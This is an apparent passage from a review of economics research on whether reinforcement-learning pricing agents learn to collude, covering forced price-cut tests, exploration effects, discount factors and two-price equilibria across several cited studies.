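Against the deviator's average price, retaliating at 1.54 costs the rival only about 0.001 in profit. A firm that knew the deviator's price in advance and cared only about the current period would have chosen almost the same price.

The answer changes if the rival expects the deviator to stay at 1.74. The rival's best response is then 1.59, and going down to 1.54 sacrifices about 0.003 in profit. That is less than 1 percent of the period's profit, and the rival would still earn more than by staying at 1.78. A Q-table doesn't store an expectation that would show which case applies, but its values reflect what the agent's opponents charged after similar situations during training. If those opponents usually dropped their prices too,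 the agent learned to retaliate under conditions like those in the top row.

These averages could hide real sacrifices in individual sessions. If a rival cut its price to 1.43 while the deviator charged 1.70, the rival would give up about 0.023, or 7 percent of the profit available. Another session with the opposite mismatch would bring both averages back towards the middle. The comparison also covers only one period, so it leaves out any effect of the rival's price on how quickly both prices recover.

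Even so, by this estimate, pursuing current profit can account for most of the average retaliation but not for the agents' restraint before it. At a settled price of 1.78, each agent passes up an extra 0.03 in profit every period by not undercutting.

### Returning from any starting point

Calvano and colleagues also ran the frozen policies from each of the 225 states to see where play led. In 92 percent of sessions, play eventually returned to the settled prices from every state, and in 98 percent it failed to return from fewer than three states. A price pair or cycle that the policies return to in this way is called an attractor.

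Calvano and colleagues show the map for one session in detail. The route back took 6 periods on average and 18 at most, and many routes passed through the same few states. From almost every starting point, both agents first moved to similar low prices and then raised them together.

This is far from what chance would produce. If both agents' tables prescribed random prices, all 225 states would lead to a single attractor in only about 8 percent of pairs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that exploration is responsible, since high prices can survive constant accidental deviations only if the agents learn to restore them. The funnel shape may also explain much of the convergence. If most states lead to a few similar low-price states, their routes merge there and follow the same path back, whatever purpose the low prices originally served.

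The maps also show that the agents respond in much the same way whether one or both have changed their prices. This is odd for a punishment, since after a joint change there is no single undercutter to deter. Under Harrington's two-price scheme, firms that have both dropped to the low price go straight back to the high one. The trained agents generally pass through low prices before returning, even after a joint change.

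### Agents that take turns

In the standard simulation, both agents set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had them take turns, because competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same time. Each price lasts two periods. The products are identical, so the firm with the lower price gets all the customers, and firms with equal prices share them. At a price of p, customers buy 1 − p units in total, and production costs nothing.

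Klein's agents choose from seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. Joint profit is highest when both charge 1/2, which earns each agent 0.125 per period. An agent's choice depends only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 entries instead of 3,375.

Klein trained 1,000 pairs for 500,000 periods each, with the same discount factor of 0.95. In 667 pairs, both agents earned more than a competitive benchmark and played best responses to each other. Of those pairs, 241 reached the highest joint profit, and Klein reports the forced-deviation test for these 241. After the cut, prices spiralled downwards and then returned to 1/2 within a few periods, and the deviator lost more than it had gained from the cut.

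The deviator was bound to lose because Klein had selected pairs in which neither agent could gain from any change of strategy, and a forced price cut is one such change. The evidence for deterrence is therefore the 667 pairs that passed the best-response check, while the forced cut shows what form the punishment takes.

It also shows how averages can mislead. In each of Klein's pairs, the price jumps straight back to 1/2, but the average price recovers gradually because different pairs jump at different times. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, makes the broader point that average prices and profits in such simulations hide distinct prices, cycles and collusive regimes. Calvano and colleagues checked how much responses varied across sessions. They found considerable variation, especially in the first periods after the cut, but averaging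 did not produce the drop and recovery.

Retaliation is immediately profitable in Klein's market. If one agent cuts its price to 1/3 and its rival stays at 1/2, the rival sells nothing. Matching the cut would earn the rival 0.111 in that period, and cutting to 1/6 would earn it 0.139. An agent would therefore prefer either response to staying at 1/2 even if it ignored the effect on its rival's later prices.

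Ending the price war is the step that costs money. When both firms charge 1/6, each earns 0.069 per period. The first to return to 1/2 sells nothing until the other raises its price too, and might still sell nothing if the other stops at 1/3. If an agent learns to make this jump because of the profits that follow, it has learned an action that is profitable only because of its rival's later price. If any step in this price war is instrumental, the price rise is a better candidate than the retaliation, although a badly learned table entry could also produce the jump.

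Klein's agents also cannot direct their retaliation at an offender. An agent that sees a price of 1/3 has no record of its own previous price or of who moved first, so it responds the same way whether its rival has undercut it or is retaliating.

With 25 prices instead of 7, hardly any pairs reached mutual best responses. Most settled into cycles in which the agents undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price. The same agent always made the jump, while the other benefited without bearing the cost. In these cycles, agents routinely cut their prices after a rival does, without a forced deviation to start the cycle. A downward spiral followed by a recovery can therefore occur in ordinary play, including in pairs where at least one agent could earn more by changing its strategy.

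### Agents that use neural networks

An agent that learns with a table can choose only from a short list of prices and must learn about each one separately. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports the forced-deviation test on agents without these limits, in the same market that Calvano and colleagues used. The agents learn by soft actor-critic, in which one neural network (the critic) estimates the value of prices and another (the actor) sets them, with some randomness for exploration. They can charge any price within the usual range and maximise average profit per period instead of a discounted total.

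The study trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. It then switched off learning and randomness, let each pair settle for 50 periods and forced one agent to charge the myopic best response for one period. Only 36 percent of the cuts were unprofitable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 43 percent. Profitable cuts typically gained very little. Across all tests, the median change in profit was a gain of 0.003 percent, and three quarters of the results were at or below 0.017 percent.

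Those gains are tiny largely because of how the study measures them. It averages the change in profit over 100 periods, so a gain made in a single period shrinks a hundredfold. These agents also charged less than the Q-learners. Their profit gain averaged about 0.30, which corresponds to both firms charging about 1.56. By the demand formula, the best cut from 1.56 raises one period's profit by about 1 percent if the rival never responds, or 0.01 percent when averaged over 100 periods. The measured gains are therefore about what a cut would bring without retaliation, so their small size is not evidence that retaliation almost deterred the cuts.

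An unprofitable cut doesn't always indicate successful collusion either. After 10,000 periods of training, when prices were still close to the Nash price, 41 percent of the tested cuts were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end of training. An agent that already charges close to its myopic best response has almost nothing to gain from cutting its price to that level.

The clearest cases of punishment are among the pairs that passed the test after full training. The rival answered the cut with a low price, and the two agents then raised their prices together in small steps until they were back where they started. When the study repeated the forced cut for five periods, 83 percent of the cuts that had been unprofitable when made for one period were still unprofitable. About 30 percent of all the tested cuts were unprofitable both times.

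Some pairs had two attractors. In a run that the study examined in detail, one attractor was at a high price and the other was close to the Nash price. After small cuts, the agents returned to the high price, but after a large cut both stayed near the Nash price. The response to large cuts looks like the grim trigger that Calvano and colleagues never saw in their simulations. But the retaliator is stuck at the low price too, and the map of prices doesn't show whether the agents learned this response because it deters cuts or just never learned to raise prices again.

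A neural network adjusts its estimates for neighbouring prices together, so it tends to respond to a small change with a small change. The table-based agents in Calvano and colleagues' study responded to small and large cuts alike. The neural network's mild response to small cuts therefore fits the suspicion that the table-based agents overshot because they stored each situation in a separate row, although the two kinds of agent differ in other ways too.

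The study also tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the pricing rule directly and limits how much each update can change it. The PPO agents reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever their rival did. Their prices were the highest in the study, but a rival could have undercut them without being punished.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite for PPO. In a market with the same demand formula and 15 allowed prices, their PPO agents had a profit gain close to 0. Pairs of deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-table with a neural network, reached about 0.1, roughly what agents would score by rounding the Nash price up to the next allowed price. Only pairs with ordinary Q-tables priced clearly above the competitive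 level, with a profit gain of about 0.6. Each figure comes from 20 runs. PPO's prices were nearly competitive in this study and nearly monopolistic in the other, so the choice of method alone does not determine how high prices go.

Deng and colleagues also ran what amounts to a longer and more demanding forced-deviation test. They trained Q-table agents against each other for a million periods, froze one, and paired it with a new neural-network agent that kept learning for 100,000 periods. The new agent could search for the prices that worked best against the frozen policy, instead of making one prescribed cut.

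The newcomers found a profitable way to undercut the frozen agents. The frozen agents kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80 on average, while the newcomers settled at around 1.60. Most newcomers had profit gains above 1, so they earned more than a firm does when both charge the monopoly price. The frozen agents' profit gains clustered around 0. If the two prices stay at 1.60 and 1.78, the demand formula gives profits of 0.355 and 0.225, which match this outcome almost exactly. These prices can last only if the frozen agent keeps charging about 1.78 after its rival has charged 1.60, which means it is not retaliating.

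This conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' conclusion that even a very smart opponent would have few opportunities to exploit their trained agents. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until both policies had stopped changing, and their pairs reached a profit gain of 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for Deng and colleagues' pairs. Deng and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of periods, so some of their Q-tables may have been less well trained. If so, high prices in their Q-table pairs lasted partly because neither agent had learned that it could undercut the other without a price war.

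## Experiments that remove memory or concern for the future

Agents may charge high prices only because they have not learned about the gain from undercutting. This can be tested by training agents that punishment cannot influence. An agent with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, so its rival can undercut it without being punished. An agent with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to later profit, so the threat of a price war next period cannot deter it from cutting its price now. If prices stay high after either change, something other than the threat of retaliation must be keeping them high.

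Removing memory shrinks an agent's table from 225 rows to one, so once the table is frozen, the agent charges the same price in every period and cannot retaliate against its rival. Setting the discount factor to 0 removes an agent's reason for restraint, but it can still retaliate, because matching a rival's low price usually raises its profit immediately.

Discount factors between 0 and 0.95 give a finer test. Grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.39, but shorter punishments require a higher one. In Harrington's two-price scheme, a firm that undercuts gains 0.074 now and loses 0.115 one period later, so the scheme deters undercutting only if the discount factor is at least 0.65. If brief price wars hold prices up, prices should start to fall well before the discount factor is lowered to 0.39.

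### The standard market with less patience or no memory

Calvano and colleagues retrained their agents at a range of discount factors. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 0.80 to about 0.16 as the discount factor dropped to about 0.35, and the fall began at discount factors well above the grim-trigger threshold. A profit gain of 0.16 is barely above the 0.12 that comes from rounding up the Nash price.

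As the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, although less patient agents should find high prices harder to sustain. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the speed of learning is the cause. A settled Q-value equals π/(1 − δ), where π is one period's profit and δ is the discount factor. Each update adds α × π of new profit, where α is the learning rate, so new profit is α(1 − δ) of the total. With a learning rate of 0.15, this share is 0.75 percent at a discount factor of 0.95 and 15 percent at 0. The impatient agent therefore overwrites its past experience twenty times as fast, and a few random prices from a rival that is still exploring heavily can distort its estimates.

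Agents without memory also priced close to the Nash level, with profit gains only slightly above what rounding produces. Calvano and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to compete when competing is the only rational strategy, and that the high prices elsewhere must come from more sophisticated strategies.

Removing memory also makes the learning problem far easier, which weakens that inference. A memoryless agent has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375. Under the main exploration schedule, it would try each price at random about 16,700 times, whereas an agent with memory visits each entry at random only about 20 times. The memoryless agents may have found a gain from undercutting that agents with memory would also have found with as much practice.

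### High prices where punishment is impossible

Earlier simulations had produced the opposite result. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated firms that chose output instead of prices. The firms held back output, though usually not as far as a monopolist would, and the paper presented Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusion without any punishment mechanism.

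Calvano and colleagues point out that the firms in that study cut output even further when they had no memory and no concern for the future. If the threat of punishment had been restraining them, removing it should have raised output, so poor learning is the more likely cause of the low output.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) traced a failure of this kind to the way agents update their values. Its two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, at any price up to 10, and firms with equal prices share the sale. The agents choose from 100 prices, have no memory and care only about current profit, so competition should push the price down to 2.03 or 2.13, the two Nash prices on this grid.

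In one version, an agent updates only the value of the price it has just charged, as in standard Q-learning. Over 100 runs, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. In the other version, the agent also calculates what each of the other 99 prices would have earned against its rival's actual price, and updates all 100 values. Every run settled at 2.13 after about 105 periods.

The starting values explain much of the gap. Asker and colleagues used optimistic initialisation, drawing these values at random from between 10 and 20, above the maximum possible profit of 8. The agent always charges the price with the highest value. When the profit falls short of that value, the agent lowers the value and moves on to another price, so it explores without random choices.

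If both agents end up at 8.34, each earns 3.17, and either could earn 6.24 by cutting to 8.24 and winning the whole market. But an agent may have sold nothing at 8.24 earlier, when its rival was charging less. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, fifteen such periods lower a starting value of 15 for that price to below 3.17. After that, 8.24 never looks best, so the agent never tries it again or learns that it has become profitable. An agent that updates every value would see the opportunity after one period at 8.34.

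Asker and colleagues then added random exploration for twice as long as the original agents took to settle, which lowered prices only to a limited extent. Prices fell much more when the agents were given the information that customers buy less at higher prices, which lets an agent correct some of its values for prices it has not charged. With five firms, prices showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

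Asker and colleagues also trained agents that could remember last period's prices and gave weight to future profit. Even when these agents updated all their values at once, they charged supracompetitive prices, though much lower ones than agents that updated one value at a time. The researchers show that the prospect of lower profits after a price cut can explain part of the rise above the Nash price. By comparing these agents with others that could not respond to past prices, they also conclude that a significant part of the rise has nothing to do with punishment.

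### Values learned from an experimenting rival

Random exploration can mislead agents when both explore at once. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that agents first estimate what each price earns while their rivals are also experimenting. Those estimates can differ a good deal from what the same prices earn once both agents charge the prices they prefer. If both agents then reduce their exploration together, neither may discover that it could gain by cutting its price alone.

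The demand formula of the standard market can illustrate how this happens. Suppose two identical agents with no memory and no concern for the future each learn what every price earns on average against a rival that prices at random. A price of 1.58 has the highest average profit, 0.314. When both agents stop exploring and charge 1.58, each earns only 0.266, because its rival no longer charges the much higher prices that had raised the average. Each agent's estimate of the profit from 1.58 then falls until another price looks better. Both agents switch to that price and again earn less than they had estimated.

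When both agents charge 1.70, they no longer earn less than their stored value (0.304 against 0.300), so they keep charging it. Their profit gain is about 0.71, although neither can retaliate and neither gives any weight to future profit. Either agent could earn 0.321 by returning to 1.58 alone, but it learned its stored value for that price when both were charging it.

The example works because the agents stop exploring at the same moment and move in step. If one of them kept experimenting, two trials of 1.58 at the standard learning rate would be enough to make 1.58 look better than 1.70. Lambin's model uses a similar simplification, which Xu and Zhao (2024) describe in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* as purely random exploration followed by no exploration. They also credit Abada and colleagues with showing that imperfect exploration can produce supracompetitive profits.

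Lambin reports that the memoryless version of Calvano and colleagues' simulation also produces supracompetitive prices. This conflicts with their finding that its profit gains barely exceed the rounding effect. Lambin argues that simultaneous experimentation and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishments, and that the prices and punishments do not cause each other.

The memoryless result supports only part of that account. High prices among agents that cannot retaliate would show that retaliation is not necessary for high prices, but retaliation could still help keep prices high among agents that can. Nearly all forced price cuts lost money for the agent that made them, so even an agent that first settled on a high price by mistake might now have a good reason to keep it.

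### Cooperation through coupled estimates

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out mathematically how two agents can keep cooperating without any threat. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent starts with two dollars and either invests them in a shared pool (cooperation) or keeps them (defection). The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally.

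With g at 1.8, each agent earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns 1.8 and the defector earns 3.8. Each agent therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The agents have no memory, so each stores only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. They choose at random in 10 percent of periods, so each tries the option with the lower value about once in 20 periods.

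The cycle runs as follows:

1. Both agents cooperate. The value of cooperating stays close to what mutual cooperation earns.
2. Each agent occasionally defects at random and earns 3.8 instead of 3.6. The value of defecting slowly rises until, for one agent, it overtakes the value of cooperating.
3. That agent starts to defect regularly. Its partner now earns 1.8 from cooperating, so the partner's value for cooperation drops quickly and it begins to defect as well.
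4. Both agents earn 2. They update the value of defecting in almost every period, and it falls fast. They rarely try cooperating, so its value stays near the level it reached while both were cooperating.
5. The value of defecting soon drops below the value of cooperating. The agents return to cooperation at nearly the same time, so neither learns how badly cooperating pays against a partner that keeps defecting.

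Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's payoff depends on what both of them do. For agents that start with identical values, Banchio and Mantegazza derive a formula for the share of time spent cooperating, which gives about 99 percent in this example. Cooperation disappears only if the agents make more than about two thirds of their choices at random, far above the 10 percent or less that researchers normally use.

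In the third step, one agent defects and its partner soon does the same because its own earnings have fallen. The partner has no record of what the other agent did, so its response only looks like retaliation. Banchio and Mantegazza write that the outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a market where firms monitor each other imperfectly and punish deviations. A price war among agents that are still learning is therefore poor evidence that either has learned a punishment strategy.

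However, coupling cannot produce the price wars in the forced-deviation test, because the agents have stopped learning by then, and frozen agents without memory would keep charging the same prices. Coupling might explain how a pair first reached high prices, but a frozen agent's response to a price cut must come from the rows of its table.

Like Asker and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza found that high prices depend on updating values at different speeds. They proved that agents which update every value at the same rate learn to defect, because the value of cooperating then falls as soon as the other agent stops cooperating.

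### Genuine and spurious collusion

In a 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues argued that how agents explore largely determines whether a simulation produces genuine collusion, which depends on anticipated retaliation, or spurious collusion, in which agents miss a chance to earn more.

The experiment compared two kinds of exploration in a market much like that of Asker and colleagues. The products were identical, each unit cost 1 to make, and the monopoly price was 2. One group of agents began with optimistic values and made no random choices. The other began with neutral values and made random choices that became less frequent over time. The experiment included 1,000 simulations for each setting.

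Without memory, the optimistic agents settled on prices well above cost. The agents that explored at random nearly always reached about 1.07, the lowest allowed price above cost, and never ended more than one price step above that.

Calvano and colleagues then gave the agents a memory of last period's prices. The optimistic agents charged high prices even with a discount factor near 0, when the threat of a later price war could not have been the reason. The random explorers priced competitively at low discount factors, but their prices rose with the discount factor until they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the random explorers punished it, but the optimistic agents with no memory or a discount factor near 0 did not.

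This accounts well for the main result of Asker and colleagues, whose agents relied on optimistic values. Calvano and colleagues explain Waltman and Kaymak's result differently. In Waltman and Kaymak's study, the chance of trying a price depended on its current value, and a "temperature" setting controlled how random the choice was. Calvano and colleagues think the temperature fell too quickly for the firms to learn properly. They attribute Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles to optimistic starting values combined with too little random exploration.

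The reply's experiment with identical products does not resolve the conflict with Lambin over how memoryless agents behave in the standard market. When products are identical, a small undercut wins every customer and nearly doubles the firm's profit, so even a poor learner should notice it. In the standard market, the best cut from 1.78 raises a period's profit by only about 9 percent, so an agent could easily miss it even if it learns to undercut when products are identical.

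Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, use much the same definition of collusion. In the work they review, they find credible punishments only among table-based agents that have a short memory and set prices simultaneously, and they call even those punishments fragile. Under their definition, memoryless agents cannot collude. But meeting the definition does not show why agents arrived at high prices, because a pair could reach them through poor learning and acquire deterrent responses along the way.

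### What else changes with the discount factor

The drop in profit gain from over 0.80 to 0.16 is the best evidence in these experiments that concern for future profit helps keep prices up. Retaliation affects an agent's value estimates only through later profits, and a lower discount factor gives those profits less weight. But lowering the discount factor also changes how the agent learns, in at least two ways.

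Xu and Zhao separate them by splitting the Q-learning update in two:

new value = old value + α(1 − δ) × (π/(1 − δ) − old value) + αδ × (highest value − old value)

The first added term moves the estimate towards what the price would be worth if it earned this period's profit forever. The second moves it towards the agent's highest current value, whatever the price has just earned. With the standard learning rate of 0.15, the two weights are:

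| Discount factor | Weight on this period's profit | Weight on the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 0.1425 |
| 0.35 | 0.0975 | 0.0525 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the second term dominates the update and can raise a price's stored value even after the price earns a low profit. Suppose a memoryless agent's highest stored value is 6.4, and it randomly tries a price with a stored value of 5.0. The price earns 0.20, which would be worth 4.0 if earned in every period forever. The update still raises the stored value to about 5.19, because it is calculated as if the agent will return to its highest-valued price in the next period.

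Xu and Zhao study memoryless agents in markets where the cheapest firm takes every customer. They prove that, with a small and constant amount of exploration, only the Nash outcome is stable in the long run. Undercutting gradually lowers the agents' inflated value estimates for low prices, but random trials of unprofitable prices inflate them again. The time needed to reach Nash therefore grows extremely quickly with the discount factor. When Xu and Zhao stopped one of the two agents from trying unprofitable prices, the pair reached Nash in a reasonable time.

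In these simulations, more patient agents keep prices high for longer even when they cannot retaliate. Some of the fall in prices that Calvano and colleagues observed could have the same cause. A lower discount factor might have helped their agents find profitable price cuts without changing how much the threat of punishment deterred them.

Calvano and colleagues' explanation for the small rise at discount factors below 0.35 suggests a distortion in the opposite direction. If faster updating leads agents to learn worse and charge more, then it also offset part of the fall in prices at higher discount factors, and the true effect of patience is larger than the measured one. The profit gain alone does not show which of the two distortions was stronger. Adjusting the learning rate cannot remove both, because any pair of weights in the table corresponds to exactly one learning rate and one discount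 factor.

At a discount factor of 0.95, Xu and Zhao's mechanism should also keep prices high among agents without memory, but Calvano and colleagues found that these agents priced close to the Nash level. If that finding is right, slow learning of this kind is not enough to produce high prices in the standard market. This is only a partial test because memoryless agents have a much smaller table to learn, and Lambin disputes the finding. A better comparison would give agents with and without memory similar practice per table entry, lower the discount factor for both, and measure how much further prices fall among those with memory.

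Even then, the result would mainly concern restraint, because retaliation costs almost no current profit and an impatient agent might learn it too. Patience should matter more for the recovery, when an agent loses sales by raising its price before its rival does. If retaliation is only a profitable reply to low prices, agents with a low discount factor should still follow a rival's price down but have more trouble raising prices again. Lowering only the retaliating agent's discount factor and retraining the pair would test this without removing the other agent's reason for restraint.

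## Exact strategies when only two prices are allowed

With 15 prices, nobody can check every pair of strategies that two agents might learn, because the number of pairs has 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues made a complete check possible by allowing only two prices in the standard market, the Nash price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. Last period's prices can then form four combinations. A strategy assigns one of the two prices to each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and a computer can test them all. A third price would raise the number of pairs to 387 million.

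An agent's profit for one period depends on both prices:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges the high price | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Agent charges the low price | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With only two prices, an agent can undercut the monopoly price only by dropping to the Nash price, which gains it 0.030. In the full game, with 15 prices, it could cut to 1.66 and gain 0.074. The smaller gain from undercutting makes high prices easier to sustain than in the full game.

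### The three equilibria

Den Boer and colleagues count a pair as an equilibrium only if each strategy is a best response after all four combinations of prices, including those that never occur in settled play. When the discount factor is 0.95 and exploration has almost stopped, three pairs pass. In each of them, both agents use the same strategy:

- **Always defect:** charge the low price whatever happened last period.
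- **Grim trigger:** charge the high price if both agents did so last period, and the low price otherwise.
- **Win-stay lose-shift:** follow Harrington's two-price scheme, with the high price after matching prices and the low price after a mismatch.

A win-stay lose-shift agent keeps its price after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Den Boer and colleagues accept both this strategy and grim trigger as reward-punishment schemes, but of the two, only win-stay lose-shift brings the high price back after an accidental cut.

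### What restraint and retaliation are worth

If both agents use win-stay lose-shift and keep charging the high price, each has a discounted profit of

0.3375 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.750

An undercut sets off the scheme's one-period price war. From the start of that price war, each agent's discounted profit is

0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.750 = 6.6354

An agent that undercuts once therefore gets

0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.6354 = 6.672

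This is 0.078 less than keeping its price up, so restraint pays. It would stop paying only if the discount factor fell below

(0.3679 − 0.3375) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.265

The agent that has been undercut faces a different choice. Its rival also follows win-stay lose-shift and is about to charge the low price again. If the agent retaliates, it gets 6.635. If it keeps its price high for one more period, it only delays the price war. That option is worth

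0.1180 + 0.95 × 6.6354 = 6.422

Retaliating is better by about 0.214. Roughly half of this, 0.105, is extra profit in the same period, and the rest comes from bringing both prices back up a period sooner. None of it comes from deterring another undercut, since the calculation holds the rival's strategy fixed.

Retaliation pays here because the rival's rule also sets a low price next. Suppose the rival instead returned to the high price right after undercutting and followed win-stay lose-shift in every other situation. The agent could then get 6.750 by keeping its price high. If it retaliated, it would earn 0.3679 immediately but start a price war and end up with 6.672. A patient agent with accurate values would therefore not retaliate.

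A short-sighted agent would retaliate in both cases, because the low price is always the myopic best response. Retaliation in the two-price game therefore never reduces the retaliator's profit in the current period, but returning to the high price does. Under win-stay lose-shift, both agents charge the high price after a period in which both charged the low one, although either agent would earn 0.030 more by keeping its price low while its rival raised its own.

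### Punishment has to wait for exploration to fade

These calculations assume that the rival always follows its strategy. An agent that is still exploring often does not, which changes the value of restraint. From den Boer and colleagues' condition for a win-stay lose-shift equilibrium, it is possible to work out what an undercut gains and loses at different levels of exploration:

| Share of the rival's prices set at random | Extra profit now from undercutting | Later profit lost |
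|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.109 |
| 10 percent | 0.034 | 0.082 |
| 29 percent | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 50 percent | 0.049 | 0.011 |

The later loss from cutting the price shrinks because an erratic rival sets off price wars whatever the agent does, so keeping the price high prevents fewer of them. The immediate gain grows because the low price also protects the agent when the rival sets a low price by accident. Win-stay lose-shift stops being an equilibrium once the rival sets more than about 29 percent of its prices at random. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium up to about 52 percent, and above that only always defect is.

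Den Boer and colleagues checked these thresholds by training 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents. They kept the standard simulation's learning rate and discount factor but made exploration fade 25 times as fast. The exploration rate fell below the grim-trigger threshold after 6,633 periods and below the win-stay lose-shift threshold after 12,308. Pairs began to settle on each strategy at about those times and hardly ever earlier. Until then, a growing share of pairs always defected.

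An agent that always defects already charges the low price after being undercut. To move from there to win-stay lose-shift, it has to start charging the high price after rounds in which both agents charged the same price, whether high or low. Its response to an undercut doesn't change. On this route, an agent first learns to charge the low price because that is the best reply to an erratic rival. The same response becomes a punishment later, once both agents have learned to keep and restore the high price. The agent keeps updating the value of retaliating, so later experience could still lead it to stop, but it need not have adopted retaliation for its effect on the rival.

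The necessary changes take a long time. While both agents prefer the low price, they both charge the high one only if they explore in the same period. The chance of this is about 1 in 47 per period when win-stay lose-shift first becomes stable, and about 1 in 12,000 by period 40,000. Both agents must also come to prefer the high price at about the same time. If only one does, it earns 0.1180 whenever it charges that price, and its estimate for the high price drops again.

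The thresholds are unknown when there are more than two prices, but den Boer and colleagues prove that the same obstacle exists. If the agents explore enough, the standard market has only one equilibrium at any discount factor. In that equilibrium, both agents always charge about 1.58, the best price against a rival that picks prices at random.

Den Boer and colleagues also call the collusive equilibria "pre-programmed", because the designers gave the agents a memory of past prices and an exploration rate that falls towards zero. These choices do explain why the equilibria exist. But always defecting is also an equilibrium under the same design, at every level of exploration, so the design makes punishment possible but doesn't determine whether the agents will learn it.

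### Where the simulated pairs ended up

About 41 percent of the 1,000 pairs reached win-stay lose-shift, 2.4 percent reached grim trigger, and 3.6 percent always defected. The other 53 percent or so settled on pairs of strategies that are not equilibria, so at least one agent could have done better in some situation by acting differently.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. A table for two prices has only eight entries, and each agent visited every entry more than 100 times through random choices alone, compared with about 20 in the 15-price simulation. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade a hundred times more slowly, the share of pairs that reached either collusive equilibrium rose only from 46 to 55 percent. When they made it fade a hundred times faster, the share fell to 1 percent.

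Both agents charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, but only 43 or 44 percent of pairs were in a collusive equilibrium. Even if those pairs always charged the high price, the other pairs accounted for at least two fifths of the high pricing.

This result weakens the claim that Q-learning systematically learns to collude, but it does not show that the high prices in the other pairs were accidental. Den Boer and colleagues use a strict standard that disqualifies a pair for a single poor choice, even in a situation that never arises in settled play. Retaliation might still make an undercut unprofitable in a disqualified pair.

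### The same price war without a collusive equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of this kind to challenge what Calvano and colleagues had inferred from forced price cuts. Both firms charge the high price unless firm 1 was the only firm to undercut last period, in which case both charge the low price.

Both firms start at the high price, and a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price for one period. In the next period, both firms charge the low price, firm 2 in retaliation and firm 1 under its own rule. Both then return to the high price. Firm 1 earns the same sequence of profits as an agent that undercuts a win-stay lose-shift rival, so it loses from the cut at any discount factor above 0.265.

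Yet the strategies do not form an equilibrium, because firm 2 could earn more by undercutting. Firm 1 keeps its price high when firm 2 undercuts, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever, earning 0.3679 per period and raising its discounted profit from 6.750 to 7.358. The forced price cut does not reveal this because the researcher applied it to firm 1.

The example casts only limited doubt on the 15-price results. Firm 2's retaliation does punish firm 1, and a forced cut by firm 2 would have immediately revealed that firm 1 doesn't punish firm 2. If lopsided pairs like this one had been typical in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, roughly half of the forced cuts would have been profitable, but more than 95 percent lost money. The example does show that a price war that costs one deviator money doesn't prove that both agents are playing best responses, even when a researcher examines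 a single pair rather than averages.

Den Boer and colleagues suggest defining a reward-punishment scheme formally and counting the sessions that meet the definition. They also want tests beyond one-period price cuts, including permanent price increases and decreases.

Den Boer and colleagues' working paper dates from December 2022. The revised version came out online in *Management Science* in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). In the published abstract, den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". According to the working paper, at a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of the discounted total, while the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods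 to settle.

In the published abstract, Den Boer and colleagues also stress that the simulation assumes both firms use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. They present both points as reasons for competition authorities not to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms. Neither point explains why a trained agent retaliates, and the abstract does not repeat the working paper's argument about price patterns.

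### High prices that agents never learn to undercut

Some pairs could keep charging high prices without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen with any number of firms and any finite list of prices. Its agents remember last period's prices. They explore until a deadline, favouring prices with higher Q-values, and then always choose the price with the highest Q-value.

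Chica and colleagues prove that all firms will charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold when exploration ends. First, the high price must have the highest Q-value both in the current state and in the state where every firm has just charged it. Second, in the latter state, no other price may have a Q-value above the discounted profit from charging the high price forever. Both conditions concern the agents' estimates, and they can hold even if undercutting would be more profitable, because firms that always charge the high price never update their estimates for undercutting.

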